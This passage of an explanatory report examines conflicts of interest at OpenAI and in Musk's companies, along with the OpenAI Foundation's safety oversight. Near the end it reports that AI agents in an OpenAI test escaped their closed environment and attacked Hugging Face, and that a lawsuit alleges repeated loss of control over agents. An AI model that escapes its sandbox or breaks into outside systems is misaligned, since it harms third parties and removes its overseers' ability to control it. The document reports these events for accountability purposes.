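The agreement has a plausible business case. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and a right to buy is a smaller commitment than a $500 million investment would have been. Helion has also attracted another customer: Microsoft has agreed to buy power from its first commercial plant, starting in 2028. Microsoft is not fully independent of OpenAI, however, because it is a major investor in the company.

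Even so, the agreement can benefit Altman before Helion delivers any power. Helion has cited the contract in talks with prospective investors. In June 2026 Thrive Capital, an OpenAI investor, put money into Helion at a valuation of $15.5 billion, raising the value of Altman's stake to at least $4.1 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷*, a Chinese article that draws on American press reports. Outsiders can't tell how much of that rise came from OpenAI's contract. To judge the contract, they would need to know what OpenAI gave for the right to buy power and whether it asked other energy companies for similar terms.

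A recusal at OpenAI also does not cover what Altman asks of OpenAI's investors. While the Japanese group SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, he reportedly asked it to back Helion. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank may have liked Helion on its merits, but an investor trying to close a deal with OpenAI has a reason to please Altman. OpenAI's directors would never vote on such a request, so the policy would have to ban it or require Altman to report it.

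The size of Altman's stake could also matter under federal tax law. A third of Helion is just below the 35% threshold for the tax on excess benefit transactions, and Brockman's shares could count towards the total. Even then, the tax might not apply to a contract signed by OpenAI's company rather than its nonprofit.

### Reddit

Altman was a Reddit director for seven years, until 2022. Before the company listed in March 2024, he held about 12.2 million shares, which Fortune (2024) valued at roughly $435 million. They were worth more than $600 million on the first day of trading. Two months later, OpenAI and Reddit announced a partnership under which OpenAI would get access to Reddit's content and become a Reddit advertising partner.

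Reddit's shares rose 11% in extended trading after the announcement, according to RetailWire. On a holding of $600 million, that is a paper gain of $66 million. Because the gain came from the market's reaction, checking whether OpenAI had paid a fair price for the data would not have revealed it.

When OpenAI announced its partnership with Reddit, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder, that its chief operating officer had led the partnership and that its independent board had approved it. A spokesperson added that Altman had recused himself from the decision. The disclosure let readers see the conflict on the day of the deal.

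At the trial, however, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his role in negotiating the deal. Altman said it came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. Other people were in the room with him, and the board was to approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

Both accounts can be true, since Lightcap could have led the deal while Altman joined the talks. But a reader of the 2024 announcement would not have guessed that Altman had negotiated. His arrangement is also weaker than ordinary recusal, because a negotiator can concede a point before the board sees the terms.

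OpenAI's defence is stronger for the Reddit deal than for Helion. It had a legal dispute to settle, Reddit's data had an obvious use in its products, and directors without Reddit shares could reject the deal. The board's argument that it needed Altman in the negotiations is weak. He could have briefed the negotiators in writing and stayed away, which would have given OpenAI his knowledge without the conflict.

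### Cerebras, Retro and Merge

Altman's financial conflict over Cerebras is small. His stake was worth $3.2 million, and Musk's lawyer questioned him about a computing deal worth $10 billion. The Information reported that OpenAI later planned to spend more than $20 billion on Cerebras chips and receive an equity stake. Altman's shares reportedly rose more than sixfold in value in the first half of 2026, but even at $20 million, they would be less than 1% of his holdings in companies that deal with OpenAI.

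OpenAI also has a clear business reason to buy from Cerebras, because it wants alternatives to Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. The equity stake would let OpenAI share in any rise in Cerebras's value that its orders caused. There is no record of a similar arrangement with Helion, where Altman gained as a shareholder and OpenAI held only a right to buy power.

Brockman's Cerebras shares raise a more serious concern. Takeover offers usually raise a company's value, so he stood to gain if OpenAI decided to buy Cerebras. His testimony shows that he held shares during some of the discussions about buying it, but the press accounts do not give their value or show whether he stepped aside. If his holding was as small as Altman's, the conflict would hardly matter beside his $30 billion stake in OpenAI.

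Retro is harder to judge because so little about its partnership with OpenAI is public. Altman's $258 million stake is large enough to create a real conflict of interest, though the partnership itself makes sense because an AI company can help with drug research. Altman testified that he recuses himself from all related-party deals and lets the companies' boards decide, but this can't be checked because neither the terms nor any record of the approval is available. Critics have shown that he had a motive to favour Retro, but they haven't shown that OpenAI gave it unusually good terms.

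Altman's conflict of interest at Merge Labs is more about loyalty than money. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing the company and would work with it on AI. Altman would not profit directly from a higher valuation, but he sits on Merge's board, so he owes it his loyalty when it bargains with OpenAI. He also presumably wants a company he helped create to succeed. OpenAI's directors should have assessed the investment without relying on his recommendation. It is not known whether they did, or how much OpenAI invested.

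### Who the "related parties" in the draft prospectus are

OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in 2026. This brought closer scrutiny of its related-party deals and of Altman's portfolio, according to Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*. The Information obtained figures from the draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors. Wallstreetcn relayed these figures for the first quarter of the year:

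- Related parties received 45% of OpenAI's total spending.
- They received 72% of its cost of revenue, which is mostly the computing needed to run its models.
- They supplied $758 million of its revenue, 12 times as much as a year earlier.
- OpenAI paid for $488 million of computing with its own shares.

Most of the money in these figures appears to go to large investors that also supply OpenAI, above all Microsoft. Accountants count such investors as related parties because they may be able to influence the company. Altman's own companies probably account for little of the spending. OpenAI had bought no power from Helion by May 2026, and a $3.2 million shareholding would not normally make Cerebras a related party. The figures therefore do not support the claim in Wallstreetcn's article that Altman uses OpenAI for his own benefit.

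An investor that is also a supplier has a different conflict from Altman's. If a cloud company owns 25% of a lab and overcharges it by $100 million, the cloud company gains $100 million as a supplier and loses $25 million as a shareholder, for a net gain of $75 million. Altman's recusal does not address this conflict. The lab needs directors with no ties to the supplier and price quotes from rival cloud companies.

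David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, criticised how OpenAI's nonprofit handled this second kind of conflict. He testified that in its deals with Microsoft in 2023 and its restructuring in 2025, the nonprofit gave up significant value without adequately assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether it lacked money for any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more, according to Piedmont Exedra. A large stake does not prove that the nonprofit got a fair price, but Schizer's opinion rested on facts that Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume, and the jury never ruled on them.

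### What a listing would reveal

If OpenAI went public, it would have to disclose some of Altman's conflicts but not necessarily all of them. Under SEC rules, it would probably have to describe its deals with Helion, because Altman owns far more than 10% of that company. His stakes in Stripe and Cerebras are almost certainly below 10%, and he sits on Merge's board but holds no equity in it. OpenAI might be able to leave out its deals with these three companies if he had no other interest in those deals. The related-party section could therefore omit his $633 million stake in Stripe but include much smaller deals.

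In May 2026, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the SEC that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions" and asked it to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before the listing. The SEC declined to comment. The letter adds political pressure but is not a finding against Altman.

OpenAI added two banking chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards in July as it considered listing in 2027 (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both run companies in a heavily regulated industry, so they should know how to handle insider deals. In September OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). That delays when it would have to publish a full account of its dealings with Helion.

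In an October interview with Vanity Fair, Altman again discussed his lack of equity and said that if putting the mission first made OpenAI's share price drop, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). Owning no shares may make that promise easier to keep, but it would also leave Altman with more to gain personally from a rise in Helion's value than from a rise in OpenAI's. The board could reduce this conflict by requiring him to sell his stakes in OpenAI's suppliers, or to hand control of them to a trustee and give up any further gains.

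## What happens when one person controls both sides of a deal?

OpenAI's directors rejected Sam Altman's proposal to invest in Helion, and an earlier board had fired him. SpaceX's directors have far less power over Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company and controls the votes that elect its board. In March 2025 his AI lab, xAI, bought his social network X, formerly Twitter. In January 2026 Tesla, the carmaker he also runs, agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI. SpaceX bought xAI the following month.

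Musk held a majority of the votes on each side of both mergers, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock market listing. The other investors in X, xAI and SpaceX could not outvote him, so they depended on whatever protection he and the directors chose to give them.

### Why the price still matters

Someone who controls both companies may gain little from a wrong price, but the other shareholders can still lose heavily. SpaceX's purchase of xAI valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to an unnamed source in GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*. At those values, xAI's investors would get 20% of the combined company. If xAI was really worth only $150 billion, the combined company would be worth $1.15 trillion, and the original SpaceX shareholders' 80% would be worth $920 billion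 instead of $1 trillion, with the $80 billion difference going to xAI's investors.

Suppose the controller had owned 42% of SpaceX and 50% of xAI. He would have lost $33.6 billion on his SpaceX stake and gained $40 billion on his xAI stake, while SpaceX's other shareholders lost $46.4 billion. He would have had no financial reason to bargain hard for those shareholders, so someone else would have needed to do it.

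### How the companies set the prices

The X merger was an all-stock deal that valued X at $33 billion. "xAI and X's futures are intertwined," Musk said at the time, according to Fortune (2026). X's shareholders received 2.776 shares in a new xAI holding company for each share they held, and xAI's shareholders received one. Neither company was listed, so investors had no market price to check the ratio against. The prospectus's section on related-person transactions does not explain how the companies chose the ratio or who approved it.

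In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders held an advisory vote on investing in xAI, with 1.06 billion votes in favour and 916.3 million against, according to Fintool, a financial data site. The proposal failed because Tesla's rules counted abstentions as votes against, as The Deep Dive (2026) also reports. The board could reasonably read this as a narrow preference for investing, but it was hardly a clear mandate for a deal with the chief executive's own lab.

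Tesla agreed to pay $75.46 a share, the price in a $20 billion funding round that xAI announced that month. Other investors bought on the same terms, which is the best evidence that Tesla paid a fair price. But xAI's share price had risen quickly. SpaceX's accounts indicate that it held about 55 million xAI shares from the previous round, priced at $36.56 each, or about $2 billion in total. SpaceX had committed that amount in July 2025, according to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026).

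Berg (2026) reports in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* that SpaceX and xAI used separate law firms for their merger. Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Some people who worked for xAI could instead take $75.46 in cash per share, but other investors had to accept SpaceX shares. If the two options were worth the same, the deal valued a SpaceX share at about $527.

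The merger therefore seems to have taken xAI's price from the recent funding round. The round's price is useful comparability data, but it has two weaknesses. Tesla supplied a tenth of the money. Investors also bought preferred shares, which usually entitle holders to repayment before ordinary shareholders if a company fails, yet the merger gave ordinary shares the same price. The second weakness matters less for a company worth $250 billion, because repaying all the preferred shareholders would have taken only about $32 billion.

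In the table, a dash means that the sources cited here do not establish the point.

| Deal | Musk's position | Price | Special committee or outside valuation | Say for other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI buys X, March 2025 | Majority of votes in both | 2.776 xAI shares for each X share | — | — |
| Tesla invests in xAI, January 2026 | About 20% of Tesla; majority of votes in xAI | $2 billion at $75.46 a share | — | Advisory vote, which failed |
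| SpaceX buys xAI, February 2026 | Majority of votes in both | 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share | — | Cash option for some xAI workers |

Tesla's investment has done well on paper. It became about 19 million SpaceX shares after a five-for-one share split. SpaceX listed at $135 a share (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026), which made Tesla's holding worth $2.56 billion. But the gain can't show whether the merger was fair, because the listing price reflects the value of the whole combined company and doesn't show how much of that value came from xAI.

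### What Musk's companies buy from each other

SpaceX's prospectus also covers years of smaller dealings. In 2025 xAI bought $506 million of Tesla's Megapack batteries, and SpaceX bought $131 million of its Cybertruck pickups. SpaceX assures investors that its own agreements with Tesla are at least as good as those available from unrelated companies, but gives no such assurance about xAI's larger purchases. SpaceX paid the suggested retail price for the Cybertrucks, although a customer spending that much might expect a discount.

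Musk's private businesses receive much less. In 2025 xAI paid one of them $2 million in rent, and SpaceX paid his security company $4 million.

The largest disclosed deals benefit Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm founded and run by Antonio Gracias, who has sat on SpaceX's board since 2010. Subsidiaries of xAI lease computing equipment from Valor under three contracts totalling $20.2 billion in payments, guaranteed by SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries. Related debt stood at about $9 billion at the end of March 2026, according to Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*. The related-person section lists the payments but no competing quotes, so investors can't use it to judge whether the price is fair.

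Because Musk controlled SpaceX, xAI and X, accounting rules treat them as if they had always been one company, so the combined accounts leave out past transactions among the three. For example, they would not show it if SpaceX had overpaid X for advertising in 2024. They also carry over the companies' old book values instead of valuing xAI afresh. In a letter about the filing, critics objected that SpaceX had not discussed whether xAI's assets had lost value after staff left and Musk spoke of rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

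### SpaceX's approval policy

SpaceX planned to adopt a written policy on related-person transactions when it listed, which was too late to cover any of the three deals. Its audit committee must now approve or reject deals above $120,000 in which an insider has a material interest. A committee member with an interest in a deal may not discuss it or vote on it. Under the policy, certain transactions have advance approval, including executives' and directors' pay.

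The policy, as summarised in the prospectus, requires the committee to consider the relevant facts but does not require it to obtain an outside valuation or compare prices. SpaceX expected the committee to start with only two members, Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson, and to add a third within a year. If one of the two had to withdraw, a single director would decide.

SpaceX's board classified five of its eight directors as independent under stock exchange rules. Of those five, Ira Ehrenpreis is also a Tesla director, and Jurvetson sat on Tesla's board until 2020.

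Musk can replace all of SpaceX's directors. He owned about 42% of the company's equity in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). But some of his shares carry ten votes each, and the prospectus put his voting power before the listing at 85.1%. Only holders of these ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he held 93.6% of them. The company's charter also lets him compete with SpaceX and take many business opportunities to his other companies.

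### How Texas and Nevada law protect directors

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. In Delaware, a controller who uses neither a special committee nor a vote of the other shareholders may have to prove that a deal was fair. Texas law, as SpaceX describes it, places a much heavier burden on shareholders. They must overcome a presumption that the directors acted properly, and then prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

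Suppose a company buys a warehouse worth $60 million from its controller for $100 million, and its directors barely look at the price. The controller would struggle to defend the deal in Delaware, but in Texas the overpayment and the directors' carelessness would probably not be enough to win a case against them.

Few SpaceX shareholders could bring such a case anyway. To recover an overpayment, they would normally file a derivative suit on the company's behalf. Texas lets listed companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, alone or as a group, before filing one. The minimum can be set as high as 3% of the shares, and SpaceX chose that maximum. At the listing price, 3% was worth about $53 billion, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of the prospectus. Of the directors and major shareholders named in the June prospectus, only Musk and the Valor funds held that much.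 Valor could therefore challenge an insider deal alone, but it is the other party to the largest ones.

SpaceX's bylaws also ban jury trials and class actions, and they send shareholder disputes to a Texas business court, with arbitration as a fallback. Lawyers expect investors to challenge this untested system and warn that it could leave SpaceX with an impractical number of separate arbitrations, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. A federal court has already upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company.

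Texas law could also make a special committee harder to challenge. A company can ask a court at the start of a deal to rule on whether the committee's members are disinterested, and anyone who wants to dispute the ruling later needs new facts. This gives directors certainty, but shareholders may have to contest the committee before they know what price it will accept.

Nevada, where xAI was incorporated, also protects directors strongly. Its company statute generally makes them liable for damages only if a breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. An xAI investor who thought the company had overpaid for X would have needed to prove more than a bad price to win damages from its directors.

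### Lawsuits over Musk's deals

None of the significant legal cases SpaceX described in its 2025 accounts challenged either merger. This does not show that investors were satisfied, because those who doubted the price had little chance of winning.

In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar energy company that Musk's cousins had founded and whose board he chaired. Gracias was a director of both companies. Tesla shareholders sued in Delaware, and Musk had to defend the price at trial. He won, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023, even though Tesla's board had not used a special committee. Shareholders got a court's judgment on whether the price was fair, which they would be much less likely to get under Texas law.

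### The arguments for and against the deals

Musk's companies have practical reasons to work together. SpaceX wants to put data centres in orbit, and xAI needs enormous amounts of computing power. In March 2026 SpaceX announced that it would build a chip factory called Terafab with Tesla. Common control makes such projects quicker to arrange. SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI less than a month after xAI announced its $20 billion funding round.

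The merger also gave xAI cheaper capital. Some of its debt carried 12.5% interest. In March 2026 SpaceX took out a $20 billion loan at a much lower rate and used it to repay $18.9 billion owed by X and xAI, including $1.2 billion in early-repayment penalties.

But the loan was cheaper partly because lenders could now rely on SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. SpaceX's shareholders took on the risk of xAI, which had little revenue, much of it from Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). In 2025 the AI business, including X, made an operating loss of $6.4 billion and took 61% of the combined company's capital spending, while the satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion.

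The companies could also have shared engineering through contracts, which would have left each group of shareholders with its own assets. But Musk's companies sometimes start working together before agreeing on terms. SpaceX acknowledged in June that it and Tesla had not finalised the finances or intellectual property rights for Terafab or Macrohard, another joint project.

The business case for combining SpaceX and xAI is plausible, but it does not justify the exchange ratio, because a merger can make the combined company more valuable and still give one group of shareholders too much of it. The recent funding round supports xAI's price, but there is no public evidence that anyone independent of Musk negotiated how many SpaceX shares to give for xAI.

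### Can independent directors refuse a controller?

Altman doesn't control the votes that elect OpenAI's directors, so he cannot simply replace them if they reject one of his deals. But a SpaceX director who rejects one of Musk's deals could lose her seat at the next election, even if she has no financial ties to him, and the stock exchange's independence rules do not remove that threat.

Tesla is closer to OpenAI in this respect. Musk's stake of about 20% gives him great influence but would be too small to make him a controller under Delaware's current definition.

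A possible merger of SpaceX and Tesla may soon test how much their directors can resist Musk, who called it a "good idea" in October 2026. SpaceX's board formed a special committee to evaluate a merger, and Tesla formed its own to explore closer ties, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. The companies had not agreed on terms by early December, and a deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

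If Musk still owns 20% of Tesla and votes for a merger with SpaceX, he would need the support of only about 37.5% of the remaining shares. Legal experts expected objecting shareholders to have few options, according to The Business Times' *Elon Musk's next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). This time they would at least have market prices for both companies. Musk could protect them better by promising, before price negotiations begin, to drop the merger unless each company's committee and a majority of its unaffiliated shareholders approve it.

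## Can a foundation or trust oversee a lab it is tied to?

Elon Musk can replace SpaceX directors who refuse his deals. OpenAI and Anthropic keep some of that power from their chief executives by letting a separate body choose all or most of the company's directors. At OpenAI, that body is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns roughly a quarter of the company. At Anthropic, it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

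The OpenAI Foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board, and most of its wealth is OpenAI stock. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust lose no money if Anthropic delays a model, but they have to act through the directors they elect.

### What OpenAI promised in October 2025

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, and in October 2025 they agreed not to object to the new version. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, had hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Outside advice was important because the restructuring was an insider transaction,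 in which the nonprofit exchanged its rights in the old business for shares in the new company and the same people led both.

The agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the Foundation a special class of shares, Class N. While the Foundation holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets, or create most other classes of shares whose holders can vote for directors.

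OpenAI Group PBC is a public benefit corporation, so its directors would normally balance shareholders' returns against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. On safety and security issues, however, the agreement requires them to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. For example, if two more months of testing would cost the company $2 billion in sales, the directors may not count that loss as a reason to skip the tests.

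The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the Foundation's board. It reviews how the company develops and releases models, and can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company must also sign a contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The SSC's chair cannot be a company director, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees and receives the same information as the company's directors.

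Several other terms deal with conflicts of interest more directly:

- Most company directors must be independent. They can't be employees or managers, or have a tie that could compromise their judgement, but the company's board decides which ties count.
- OpenAI must have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies. The company must also have committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance, made up entirely of independent directors.
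- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director, in addition to the SSC's chair, must stay off the company's board.

The training has an obvious weakness because a company employee helps teach directors when to side against the company. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company also signed the agreement on the nonprofit's behalf. The nonprofit may still have had its own lawyer, but the signature shows how closely the two organisations work together.

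The agreement entitles California's Attorney General to regular meetings with both organisations. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change. He cannot veto the change, but the notice gives him time to go to court.

The table shows what had followed by early December 2026. Information dated September comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring and now monitors OpenAI's promises.

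| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove company directors | It still held these powers in September |
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | The rule is in the company's charter; critics question whether directors follow it |
| The SSC can halt a release | Its chair testified that it had formally requested two delays |
| Most company directors are independent | Sam Altman was the only employee on the board in September; OpenAI had not explained how it judged the others |
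| Three committees of independent directors | OpenAI had not confirmed in public by September that they existed |
| Annual training for directors on both boards | OpenAI had not confirmed in public by September that it had taken place |
| A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined in September |
| A public report on the mission at least once a year | None by early September, and none seems to have appeared since |

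The restructuring passed its first anniversary in October, but the agreement sets no date for the annual report, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026. A late report would be especially unhelpful because so much of the Foundation's oversight happens in private.

### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If they approved a launch as company directors and the Foundation then reviewed it, they would be judging their own decision. The Foundation could in theory punish a failing company board by removing its members, but most of the directors voting would have to vote to remove themselves.

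The overlap also makes it hard to negotiate contracts between the two organisations. The company must lend the Foundation, free of charge, any staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The nine shared directors owe the company loyalty too, and its other shareholders would bear most of the cost. If all nine recused themselves, only two Foundation directors would be left to decide.

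The Foundation could have well-informed directors without sharing them with the company, since the SSC's chair already gets the company's board papers and attends its meetings without voting. This weakens one argument supporters can make for the overlap, that shared directors know the company better than outsiders would. *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (CalMatters, 2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked for details of how it would preserve the Foundation's independence.

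Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Of the ten who served in early September, Not For Private Gain counts six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has stakes in OpenAI's suppliers and partners.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer.
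- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince run Nubank and BNY, which both buy OpenAI's products.

Some of these ties are more serious than others. BNY is a large bank that could presumably manage without any one AI supplier, so Vince may have little reason to protect OpenAI. A company that builds its whole product on OpenAI's models depends on OpenAI much more. If the SSC halted a new model, Sierra might lose an advantage it had promised its own customers. Customers also want low prices, unlike OpenAI's shareholders, and can suffer serious losses if a model proves unsafe.

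D'Angelo also has equity in the chipmaker Cerebras, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring agreement's first year. About two months after that agreement, OpenAI agreed to buy $20 billion of services from Cerebras. The size of D'Angelo's stake matters, as it did for Altman's small holding in the same company.

The agreement lets the company's board decide whether such ties compromise a director's judgement, so directors with ties of their own can declare one another independent. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing its test for independence and the names of all directors who pass it.

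### On what terms Paul Christiano joined

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center. He can attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

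Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware, which wanted at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. It is less clear whether it satisfies California's agreement, which requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, because Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. On a strict reading, one of the existing directors had to leave the company's board, but a looser reading counts anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that he met the requirement but calls the appointment the bare minimum.

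Christiano also kept his job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal from all evaluations makes sense because a test of a rival's model could also help or hurt OpenAI. However, it means the government loses one of its most experienced people for a central part of the centre's work. In its announcement, the foundation does not say whether he still has any financial interest in OpenAI from his years there.

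In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He argued that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Christiano has kept criticising the labs in public since his appointment. In November he said of their work on improving algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now," as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. But he has only one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board. He and the SSC's chair are also the only Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board, so any other SSC members serve on both boards.

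### What the Safety and Security Committee has done

The SSC began in May 2024 with Altman as one of its four members. It could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). The board widened the committee's authority that September, and the 2025 agreement protects those powers.

Zico Kolter, who now chairs the SSC, gave the best evidence that it uses its powers. He testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Other releases slipped because the SSC asked for more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back. This is much stronger evidence than a written policy, because Kolter was under oath and described actual delays. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the SSC held back, for how long, or what changed as a result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the SSC delayed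 a model for two days to fix a document or for two months to fix a dangerous flaw.

A review before release also comes too late for accidents that happen during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a test had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. About 700 AI agents, copies of the models working on their own, took part in the attack. OpenAI had noticed some of the warning signs. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to the test but decided they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later, after patching the server.

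Not For Private Gain argues that the attack raises doubts about whether OpenAI follows the mission-only rule. The events fit that criticism, but they also fit an ordinary failure to understand the danger. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know why staff chose not to stop the test and whether anyone considered the cost of a delay. OpenAI has not said whether the SSC knew of the earlier escapes. The company later had the SSC oversee the investigation, which could be awkward if the SSC had itself missed warnings.

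The SSC's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and still had no chief executive in September. At the trial Taylor described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety", though he was answering a question about research staff, not giving a full account of the Foundation's role. Even so, a committee without staff depends on company employees to tell it when their own tests have gone wrong.

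The Foundation could ask the company to lend it staff under the agreement, but they would presumably want to return to their old jobs. It could instead hire its own staff. A budget of $20 million a year would pay for a substantial team and would be only 2% of the minimum of $1 billion that OpenAI said in March the Foundation would spend over the next year.

OpenAI's written safety rules also lag behind the agreement. In September its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe enough to release, still dated from April 2025. It did not mention that the SSC can halt a release or that the committee belongs to a separate nonprofit. OpenAI was also supposed to add new safeguards to the framework before any model reached the most dangerous level of ability, but it had not written them when it decided that its Astra model might have reached that level in hacking. To its credit, the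 company paused a significant amount of work on Astra and related models in August while it tightened security.

In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company as defendants. Bonta sued under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so he does not need to prove that OpenAI broke the 2025 agreement. He alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

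OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations. But if Bonta is right about the subpoenas, his regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders under the agreement did not get him the information he needed.

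The lawsuit also gives the Foundation a new reason to keep quiet. If the SSC published a finding that the company had ignored warnings, Bonta could use it against both organisations. The Foundation's lawyers might reasonably advise against publication, even if the public would benefit from it.

### The Foundation's wealth is the company's stock

A funding round in March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion. If every share sold in that round was new, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%, worth $190 billion.

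If the SSC halted a major release and the company's value fell by 5%, or $42.6 billion, the Foundation would lose about $9.5 billion, more than nine times its minimum spending plan for the year. The Foundation would bear that loss, not any director personally, so the conflict would remain even if all nine shared directors left the company's board.

The mission-only rule helps because it bars directors from considering the "pecuniary interests of stockholders", and the Foundation is a stockholder. But the Foundation's money also serves its mission. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and helping society withstand risks from AI. A director could sincerely argue that a $9.5 billion loss would lead to more deaths, so an early release would be better for humanity. Directors would then be considering the share price, which the rule is meant to prevent.

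Owning stock can also make an overseer more careful, since a disaster could destroy the company. This incentive is weaker when other people bear most of the damage. If an accident caused $100 billion of harm and OpenAI had to pay for only $10 billion of it, the Foundation's share of that cost would be about $2.2 billion.

A smaller example shows how the financial interests of the Foundation and the company can diverge. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses. If OpenAI's company would otherwise have contributed, the Foundation's gift saved it money. Nobody has shown that the company would have done so, and the gift may still have been worthwhile.

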